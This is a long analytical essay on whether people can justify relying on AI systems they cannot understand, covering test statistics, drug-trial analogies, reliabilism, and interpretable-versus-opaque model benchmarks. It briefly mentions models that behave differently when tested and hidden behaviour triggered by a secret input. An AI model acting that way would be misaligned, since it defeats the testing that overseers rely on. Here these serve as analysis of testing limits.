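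Several readers of the essay questioned the contrast. One pointed out that evolution produces organisms with many separate parts. Flint agreed but replied that parts without descriptions are still hard to understand. Another reader imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton, who could not have worked out much about them even though engineers had designed every part. Flint accepted that what people understand is an artefact together with its documentation.

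The premise about search also has exceptions. FunSearch searched for programs and found one that mathematicians could read and learn from. The premise is more plausible if it is limited to searches for results alone. Flint suggests that researchers might change search so that it produces stories along with artefacts, but doubts that search alone could do this, because a process that only compares candidates cannot check whether a story is true of its artefact.

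Flint also kept notes while spending about five hours writing a small program, and one episode shows how design depends on testing. An online service kept returning an error code that usually means a problem with the user's credentials. Flint spent some time trying to fix the credentials, then tried different project names and discovered that this service also returned the code for projects that didn't exist. The first explanation was simple and familiar but wrong, and only an experiment revealed the mistake. So people who understand an artefact still need tests to check their understanding.

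### What testing can establish

After a million independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the sorting network's failure rate is below about three in a million. In general, n such tests rule out, with the same confidence, any failure rate p above about 3/n. We get this bound by setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 0.05 and taking logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, np is about 3.

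Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

A computer can run three million sorting tests quickly, but many systems are much slower to test. If an aircraft part must fail no more than once in a billion hours of flying, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a fleet of a thousand more than 340 years.

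Engineers who understand how an aircraft is built can establish its reliability with far fewer tests. Suppose either of two mechanisms can lower the landing gear, and each fails once in 100,000 flights. About 300,000 tests of each mechanism without a failure would support those figures. If the failures are independent, both mechanisms will fail together about once in ten billion flights. Confirming that directly would take 30 billion tests of the whole aircraft. The engineers can justify assuming independence only if they know how the mechanisms work, for example that the two don't share a pump. This may be the best argument for Flint's position, because knowledge of the parts lets a feasible number of tests support a very demanding claim. Nobody can do the same calculation for a network without knowing what its parts are.

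The 3/n rule also holds only while new inputs come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a system always fails on a certain kind of input that makes up one in ten million of the test cases. There is about a 74 per cent chance that three million tests will include no such input and the system will pass. If one in a hundred inputs is of this kind once the system is in use, the failure rate will be 100,000 times as high as it was in testing. Some hidden behaviours can't be found with any feasible amount of querying. If a system misbehaves only when it receives one secret 128-bit number, a tester who had tried a billion numbers a second since the universe began would almost certainly not have found it.

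Whether testing suffices depends on how low the failure rate has to be, how many tests people can run and whether the inputs will stay the same. Flint's premise that it suffices only for simple artefacts is therefore not quite right. A film recommender can be extremely complex, yet a few thousand tests may be enough because a failure only means that someone watches a film they don't enjoy. A simple valve in a chemical plant may need more assurance than any test programme could give.

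The first premise is incomplete as well. One of Flint's readers observed that a program formally proven to sort correctly deserves trust even if nobody can follow it, and a certificate can likewise justify trust in a single output. Proofs are rare outside mathematics and computing, but people in many other fields have relied on things they did not understand.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

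Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century by 2019, when the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that its mechanism was still uncertain. He uses both cases to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable.

London also argues that explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many people expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine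 in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although they are usually based on a theory about the disease. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, a careful trial is better evidence than an explanation, and a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice".

The evidence for these medicines came from randomised trials and long experience with patients. Opaque medical systems can have similar evidence. London recommends comparing them with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and using each system only for the tasks on which it has passed, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Passing such a trial would be a good reason to rely on a network that looks for disease in eye scans.

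The analogy with drugs is weaker for other systems. A tablet contains the same compound from year to year, but a developer may replace a model every few months, and trial results for the old version may not hold for the new one. A general-purpose assistant also lacks a drug's short list of approved uses. And a model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. Even drug trials can miss rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above about one in a thousand.

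A system can also pass its tests yet mislead the people who use it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Using the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have denied it to people who depended on it. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

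London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could answer. On this view, the remedy is to validate a system for the exact decision it will inform. That is sound advice, but tests on past patients would have kept confirming the network's ranking, because those with asthma had received intensive care. Somebody had to see the ranking and know enough medicine to find it odd. A trial that let the network allocate beds could also have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients at risk.

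### Trusting a process because it is reliable

The case for aspirin fits process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

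Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to follow. Under their version, computational reliabilism, someone is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Goldman's theory doesn't ask for reasons to think that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do, and they name four places to find them:

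- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations that researchers wanted to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that have worked before, in similar cases, deserve more confidence.
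- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the models and results. This is weak evidence on its own, because one expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic.

Each of these methods also needs justification, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of justification ends. Flint's argument has the same difficulty, since people who break a machine into parts eventually have to trust something about the smallest ones.

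In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, but the four kinds of evidence don't all transfer well to trained networks. Validation does, because testers can compare a network's answers with known facts. Verification is harder because a network that recognises faces, unlike a weather simulation, doesn't start from written equations that the program can be checked against. Robustness analysis is less convincing when networks learn from the same data, because they may share mistakes. Many of the sorting networks had the same trouble with consecutive numbers, so their agreement on ordinary lists was no evidence that they handled consecutive numbers well. A good track record counts for less after the developer changes the network or people start to use it for something else. Experts can help only where they can tell good results from bad.

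Under reliabilism, a high test score is not enough to justify relying on a system. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses a network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Its developers had not built in any concept of criminality or connected the result to research on the social and psychological causes of crime. Durán argues that accuracy was the wrong kind of evidence for the claim that the network could identify criminals.

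The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a harder problem. A rare but serious error can destroy trust in a system while barely changing its success rate. Durán illustrates this with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. The software module came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, so its success rate made it look reliable. Engineers had not properly checked it against the new rocket's flight path.

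Durán replies that people should first find out whether a serious error was random. If it recurs in independent runs, it is almost certainly systematic, and something was wrong with the evidence for the system's reliability. Some of the evidence may have been missing. One program flagged a patient as a likely drug abuser because prescriptions for the patient's pets were listed under the patient's name, and nobody had checked for this. In other cases the evidence was sound but held only under certain conditions. Tests on uncovered faces can show that a face-recognition system is reliable for those faces, but they provide little evidence that it is reliable for people in surgical masks.

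This is a reasonable way to revise beliefs after a failure, but it helps less before the first one. To state the right conditions in advance, people need to know what could affect the system, and that already requires some understanding. Understanding a system also helps people diagnose its failures. Investigators traced the loss of Ariane 5 to a single conversion in code they could read. If a network had been in control, they might have learned that it failed at high speed without learning why, or what else would make it fail.

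### Using an opaque system for hints

Scientists can avoid much of this problem by using a network only to suggest ideas that they then confirm in some other way. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding, but not when the output only helps them decide where to look.

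One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, but had no precise idea of what it was. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, when chance would have given about 25 per cent, so some link probably existed. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and made a conjecture. They constructed awkward knots that broke the conjecture, corrected it and proved that, for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot K,

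|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two other geometric measurements. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would still be valid if the network had been wrong about most knots.

Duede's other example is about predicting where aftershocks occur. The researchers scored forecasts by the chance that a place with an aftershock gets a higher rating than a place without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three quantities, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. One was the maximum change in shear stress, the force that makes rock slide sideways. According to Duede, the case for the improved theory rests on its fit with physics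 and its own predictions, not on the network.

The evidence came from a proof in the first example and from physics and earthquake records in the second. The network only had to be good enough to be worth consulting, because a bad hint would only have wasted some of the researchers' time. Flint could accept both examples, since people relied on a theorem and a theory that they understood.

However, people often want to use an output directly. Duede's example is networks that predict the shapes of proteins, where the prediction is itself the result. Duede thinks opacity does block justification in such cases, and that success in tests usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require. Duede adds that nobody had yet established a basis for relying on a network's outputs beyond such success, except by appealing to the network's internal logic. Durán would presumably disagree, and medicine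 is an awkward counterexample to Duede's view, since a well-run trial is close to the highest standard of evidence that doctors have.

### A wheel that got faster

People can also improve something without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues showed this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Students each had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster. They worked in chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with them.

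In the first 14 chains, the average time on the last attempt fell from about 29 seconds for the first students to about 25 seconds for the fifth. This closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the first students' speed and the highest speed possible. The students then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth students 4.47, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

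In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they affected what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the centre made mostly balanced wheels. They understood that effect better than students without a theory, but understood less about the benefit of an off-centre weight.

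The students' evidence came from timing the wheel. Each attempt gave a quick and accurate result, a bad wheel did no harm, and the laws of physics stayed the same from one student to the next. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 overview of such research, improvement in these conditions requires only that people selectively copy what has worked. Training a network is a similar process, and where users can measure results as quickly and safely as the students did, they have similar grounds for relying on it. The water company in the earlier example could not measure results this way, because the harm from lead might take years to appear.

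The experiment also didn't test what happens when conditions change, because the track stayed the same throughout. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has copied a technique may be stuck if the usual materials run out or the tool is needed for a new task, because adapting the technique will often require knowing why it worked.

Later work has also made the result less clear-cut. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a second study with the same set-up in which understanding did help people improve the wheel. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the task was artificial and that the participants, who had all learned basic physics at school, are a poor guide to how early humans developed tools. This objection matters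 less for opaque systems, whose developers have studied science too, but it does mean that the students had some relevant knowledge. They mostly tried sensible arrangements even though they could not explain them.

### Human experts are opaque too

Another objection to Flint's argument is that it applies a double standard. Nobody can read a doctor's brain, and the reasons a doctor gives for a decision may be rationalisations. London describes clinical judgment as the work of a neural network inside the clinician's head, and notes that it is often unclear whether equally qualified clinicians would reach the same conclusion from the same data.

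One of Flint's readers made the objection about the sorting network on which lives depend. This reader would choose the network over a person if it had passed several million tests and future lists would be similar. The reader added that people would find it ridiculous to build a system that needed a human to sort perfectly, and would demand a different system. They should react the same way when the sorter is a network. Society relies on fallible people to run nuclear reactors and factories, and limits the risk by designing everything around them so that one mistake is not fatal.

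Flint conceded that the example was unrealistic but replied that some conditions must never fail. For instance, an AI system should never push the atmosphere's temperature outside the range people can survive. Flint argued that people need to look inside the system to be confident that it won't. The reader doubted that a slip in a single output would cause anything so drastic, since people don't jump into volcanoes by accident. The reader thought a system was more likely to cause such a disaster on purpose, so people should worry about what it is trying to achieve. But the reader accepted that people will hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which makes their errors more serious than a single person's, and that this is a reason for a higher standard.

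People and machines also differ in how they make mistakes. People have long experience of how other people go wrong, for example when they are tired or in a hurry. They can also expect someone who sorts ordinary lists perfectly to manage a list of consecutive numbers, but many of the sorting networks could not. A second opinion from another doctor is useful because doctors have different blind spots, whereas copies of one model all have the same ones.

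Testers can run a neural network on a million cases, adjust it and run it again, which they could not do with a doctor. London counts this as an advantage of software over a clinician's brain.

The double-standard objection is strongest when a system takes over a task that people already do, on the same kinds of cases, and a fair test shows that it does better. The objection doesn't justify giving an opaque system more freedom than a person would have. Institutions deal with the opacity of human experts by licensing them, auditing their work and requiring a second signature for important decisions, so treating machines equally would mean imposing similar controls on them.

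### When understanding is not enough

Some people hope for a short, elegant program for general intelligence that its makers understand completely. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an online essay, asks whether such a program would be safe. It suggests that a fairly short program is possible but would not stay readable, because it would have to learn about the world and would become more complicated as it did.

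The complexity of a sequence is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates it. The AI researcher Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. A powerful predictor therefore can't be simple, although the program that trains it may be. A body of knowledge compressed as far as possible is also hard to understand. It looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it, because no pattern remains that would allow a shorter description.

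A reader of the essay noted that an intelligent system has to know countless everyday facts, such as that tyres are usually black. If programmers write all these facts into the code, it will be enormous and hard to follow. If they don't, the code must describe a way of learning such facts. That code may well be readable, but the code that trained the language model GPT-3 was readable too.

None of this shows that the finished system must be incomprehensible. Legg's theorem implies that a capable predictor will be large, but a large system can still have parts that people can describe, as a car does. The point about noise applies only to perfect compression, and engineers can leave in some repetition to help people understand the system.

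Understanding the finished system would not make it safe either. Another reader remarked that understanding an AI system well often "just means you know how the AI will kill you". Understanding can help prevent a particular kind of failure. For example, if designers know that a system never takes extremely unlikely promises seriously, they can be sure nobody will talk it into something by offering an astronomically large reward. But a safe system has to avoid every serious kind of failure, including those its designers have not considered. Yet another reader noted that a system's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its rules are simple and fully known, and that people who understand an AI system well will also find it easier to make it more powerful.

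The module that failed on Ariane 5 was ordinary, transparent code with a conversion that any programmer could have explained. According to Durán, formal verification would have caught the error.

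## What comprehensibility costs in performance

A rule against using models that nobody can understand may reduce performance. To measure any loss, researchers have to compare the best model that is simple enough for people to understand with the best model of any kind.

### The cost as a formula

Suppose people can manage a model with at most k parts. The cost of keeping to that limit is

cost(k) = min { L(f) : f ∈ F, size(f) ≤ k } − min { L(g) : g ∈ G }.

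L is the loss, for example the share of new cases that a model gets wrong. F is a family of readable models, such as lists of if-then rules, and size(f) is the number of rules in the list f. G contains every possible model, including the readable ones, so the best model in F can't have a lower loss than the best model in G.

In practice nobody knows either minimum, so researchers compare the best models they have found. They often overestimate the loss in performance because they searched poorly among readable models, and often underestimate it because they chose a weak opaque model for comparison.

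The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replaces the fixed limit with a price for each extra part. The task is then to find the f in F that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ · size(f).

λ is the extra error that people would accept to make the model one part shorter. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 34 per cent of cases wrong scores 0.37 and a list of ten rules that gets 30 per cent wrong scores 0.40, so the shorter list is better. If λ is 0.005, the shorter list scores 0.355 and the longer one scores 0.350, so the longer list is better.

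Both formulas measure comprehensibility by size, which is only a rough guide to it. Few of the comparisons below tested whether people could use the models.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should use a readable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. A simpler model built to explain the opaque one will misrepresent it in some cases unless the two always match, in which case the opaque model is unnecessary.

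A simple model can closely match an opaque system's outputs and still mislead people about how the system works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Their model included race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. Nobody outside the company could settle the question by inspecting the formula, because it is secret.

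Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is about 73 per cent (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

These would be reasons to accept some loss of accuracy, but Rudin thinks there is often no loss. On tabular data, which have rows and columns with meaningful headings such as age or income, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The formula for the cost leaves out this benefit because it holds the data fixed. However,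 this was one project without a control group, and a team with an opaque model might have found some of the same errors.

### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
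3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list came from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the rule list with the lowest possible total of error and length. It uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most candidates without trying them, and it took less than a minute on these data. Older programs add conditions one at a time without revising earlier ones. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

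*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares CORELS with COMPAS on ten test sets. With λ at 0.005, the CORELS rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average (standard deviation 1.8 points). COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time (standard deviation 1.9 points) when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of arrest. The difference is too small to matter.

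The result is a strong argument against paying for a secret score, but it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by requiring a readable model. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A proper test would compare a readable model with the strongest opaque one. Rudin also cites two other studies, which found that standard and readable learning methods predict reoffending about equally well.

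Both methods were also wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people. Although readability did not remove that disparity, it let anyone see what the rules take into account, and that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

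Why should a three-rule list do so well? Rudin's answer relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Many data sets allow many different models that are almost equally accurate. If f* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The argument is that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, connects it to noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes:

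1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data.
2. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler family of models.
3. A larger share of that family performs about equally well.
4. If still simpler functions can closely approximate the members of the family, some of those simpler functions will be nearly as accurate too.

Simple rules compare better with complex models when outcomes are noisy. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain kind of record are rearrested. No model that uses only the record can predict the outcome correctly for more than 60 per cent of them, and the rule "predict rearrest" achieves that.

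The argument depends most on the fourth step, because a million good models are no help if they are all slight variations on one complicated network. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the Rashomon set contains simpler models under certain assumptions, but an analyst with a new data set still has to find out whether a simple model works. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

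The same effect makes readable models less informative than they look. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied additive models, which score each feature separately and add up the scores. Different training methods produced equally accurate models that contradicted one another. Models that used very few features could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. Rudin regards the choice among equally accurate models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But if they pick the one that agrees with what they already believe, its accuracy is no evidence that those beliefs are right.

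### Images and language

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, where the noise makes simple and complex models perform alike. Image recognition has little noise, because a photograph that contains a chair will always contain one. A single pixel also has no meaning by itself, unlike a variable such as "three prior offences". Rudin accepts that extremely complex networks dominate computer vision and language processing.

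Researchers have built image classifiers whose calculations people can partly follow. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These networks base the identification on a weighted sum of the similarities, and they were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A person can follow the sum and look at the matching parts. But a deep network still computes how similar two parts are, and nobody could use the method by hand on a new photograph.

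The gap is much wider for language tasks. No list of rules short enough to read can translate a novel or answer questions about a contract as well as a language model can. Requiring a comprehensible model for such a task would give up nearly all of the ability, rather than a few points of accuracy.

### Readable models against the strongest ones

Rudin claimed in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. Others doubt that readable models perform well enough, even outside vision and language. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that such models can't solve many interesting real-world problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

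*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, allows a more direct comparison. The readable model it includes is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up a curve for each feature and terms for selected pairs of features. The table shows some of the results, with each method tuned and several versions of it combined. Improvability, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than the given method's, averaged over data sets. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost.

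| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM (readable) | 1292 | 14.4% |

RealMLP's lead of 277 points over the EBM implies that it would win about 83 per cent of their comparisons. The differences in error are smaller. On a data set where the best method had an error of 0.100, LightGBM would typically have an error of 0.109 and the EBM 0.117.

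Since then the strongest opaque models have improved a great deal. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), published in November, Kumo-Tabular has an improvability of 4.39 per cent, and LightGBM's has risen to 21.62 per cent. If the EBM is still as far behind LightGBM as it was in 2025, its error on the same imaginary data set would now be about 0.137. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how the gap in error between readable and opaque models can double without any readable model getting worse. Rudin's claim about neural networks no longer holds for tabular data as a whole, although the benchmark has no separate results for noisy problems.

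The choice of readable model also makes a large difference to performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested readable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a formula) did best, and linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best. An analyst who tries only linear regression may therefore blame readability for a loss that a better readable model would avoid. Rudin thinks Breiman made this mistake in 2001, when he concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict.

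An EBM can have dozens of curves, which few people could memorise and apply. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, limits the number of parts in the model. Across 40 data sets, the limited model's AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) came within 1.4 percentage points of that of tuned boosted trees, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts. EBMs did slightly better than the limited model but were much larger. However, sixteen of the data sets were artificial tests of the kind of pattern the method was built to find, and boosted trees are no longer the strongest rival.

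That kind of pattern is one source of the cost. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two markers, A and B, is high, and each is high in half of all patients, independently of the other. Either marker alone gives no information about the disease Y, while the two together settle it:

I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

A disease might occur only when exactly one of two markers, A and B, is high. A model that adds separate scores for A and B can't represent this, but one with a term for the pair can. If the disease depends on whether an odd number of three markers is high, neither single markers nor pairs give any information. Krishnamoorthy's model did worse on data sets with patterns that involve more than two features. Adding terms for three or four features at a time could capture such patterns, but the model would soon be too large to read.

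### A coupon policy in one sentence

Error rates are hard to weigh against the benefits of a readable rule. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured the cost of readability in money. The data came from a 2003 trial in which a shop that sold mostly electronics posted a $10 coupon before Christmas to a random half of 176,961 households. Zhang looked for the best rule for choosing which households should get a coupon, based on some 150 facts about past purchases.

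The readable rules were single sentences made of clauses joined by "and", "or" or "either but not both". With 150 possible clauses, each of which can be negated, there are

3² × 300³ = 243 million

sentences with three clauses. Zhang therefore chose the best single clause first, then the best addition to it, and so on. The resulting sentence targets customers who bought many items at Christmas over the last two years and did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. (Even this needs care, since it means something else if a reader groups the last two clauses together.)

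The table shows the expected profit per household on the fifth of the data that Zhang kept for testing.

| Who gets a coupon | Profit per household |
|---|---|
| Customers chosen by a neural network | $3.03 |
| Customers who fit the sentence learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Customers chosen by a causal forest, another opaque method | $2.78 |
| Customers who fit a sentence simplified from a network | $2.59 |
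| Everyone | $2.42 |

Using the sentence instead of the network cost the shop 23 cents per household, or about 7.5 per cent of the profit. The sentence still achieved 62 per cent of the network's gain over sending everyone a coupon. The difference between the two was not statistically significant once the sentence had three clauses, so the true cost could be close to zero or well above 23 cents. For a firm with ten million customers, 23 cents each would be $2.3 million per promotion. Zhang suspects that customers in this trial responded to coupons in similar ways, and expects opaque models to have a larger advantage where responses vary more.

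Although the two rules produced similar profits, only about a third of the customers chosen by the network also fitted the sentence. The shop might not care which rule it uses, but most people who got a coupon under one rule would not have got one under the other.

Zhang also compared two ways of finding a sentence. Learning it directly from the trial data gave $2.80, and finding the sentence that best imitated a network gave $2.59. This is partly because the direct method looks for the most profitable sentence, so if its search is complete, no other sentence of the same length can earn more on the same data. Imitation also copies the network's mistakes. But Zhang split the training data for imitation, using half to train the network and half to simplify it, so some of the 21-cent difference may be due to having less data at each stage. NeuroRule's rules did better when they imitated a network,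 but that advantage disappeared when the rules had to be short, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia study in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death is a good test of what a readable model is worth. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the study began in the mid-1990s, when researchers wanted to predict which patients would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

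A program that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers risk; nobody found this pattern by examining a neural network. The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it from the same data. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without that feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived more often because they received more intensive treatment.

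They used logistic regression instead, a simple additive model. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one number. On one data set it performed considerably worse than the network, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86. In random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, logistic regression would rank the two in the wrong order nine more times in every hundred than the network would. On a second data set, the AUCs differed by only about 0.02.

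Caruana and colleagues returned to the second data set, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, with an early form of the EBM. It calculates the log odds of death as

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how much being 80 adds to the total. A total of −2.2 means a 10 per cent chance of death, and adding 1 to it raises the chance to about 23 per cent.

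They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Readable model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model performed no worse than the opaque methods in the table on pneumonia, and only slightly worse on the larger problem. The table has no neural network, but the one from the 1990s would have scored roughly 0.86 on the pneumonia data. Most of the earlier loss in performance came from using a readable model that was too simple.

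The new model showed the asthma pattern again, and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get help sooner and receive more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, notes that the team had missed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had no rule about it. A more accurate network may have learned patterns that a simple model did not, and reading the simple model would not reveal them.

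The avoided error was serious, although nobody can say how many patients it would have harmed. Ordinary output tests would have missed it because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Correcting the pattern would probably have lowered the model's score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the uncorrected model is right for an insurer, which only needs to know who is likely to die under existing care.

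A test that needed only black-box access could also have found the error. Someone could have submitted each patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and seen that the predicted risk was lower with asthma. A tester could try all 46 features this way in an afternoon, and a computer could handle the 1,035 possible pairs. A doctor would still have to recognise which results made no medical sense, but the same is true of the readable model's curves. The readable model's advantage was that it displayed every pattern it used without anyone having to design a test, and let the researchers correct one pattern without disturbing the rest.

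That advantage shrinks as models grow. The model for predicting returns to hospital was given 3,956 features and ended up with more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues presented the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than going through them all. Each of the other terms is as easy to read as the one for asthma, but a mistake in one of them could go unnoticed for as long as it would in a neural network.

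## When a correct output is not enough

People have mostly wanted to understand an output to check whether it is right. A doctor who studies the curve for age in a pneumonia model, for instance, is looking for mistakes. But people may also want to understand outputs they don't doubt. Mathematicians would like to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true even if several checkers had accepted a proof. Someone who is refused a loan may want reasons even if the lender's system nearly always predicts correctly who will repay.

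### Knowing that and knowing why

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) an example of the difference. If someone says that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard can reject the answer without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers can't be even. A calculator would also show that the answer is wrong (the product is 17,947), but Buzzard's reasoning applies to every pair of odd numbers. Buzzard thinks people understand a result once they grasp its main idea well enough to reconstruct the rest themselves.

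Nobody could do that with the Riemann proof when it came out. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

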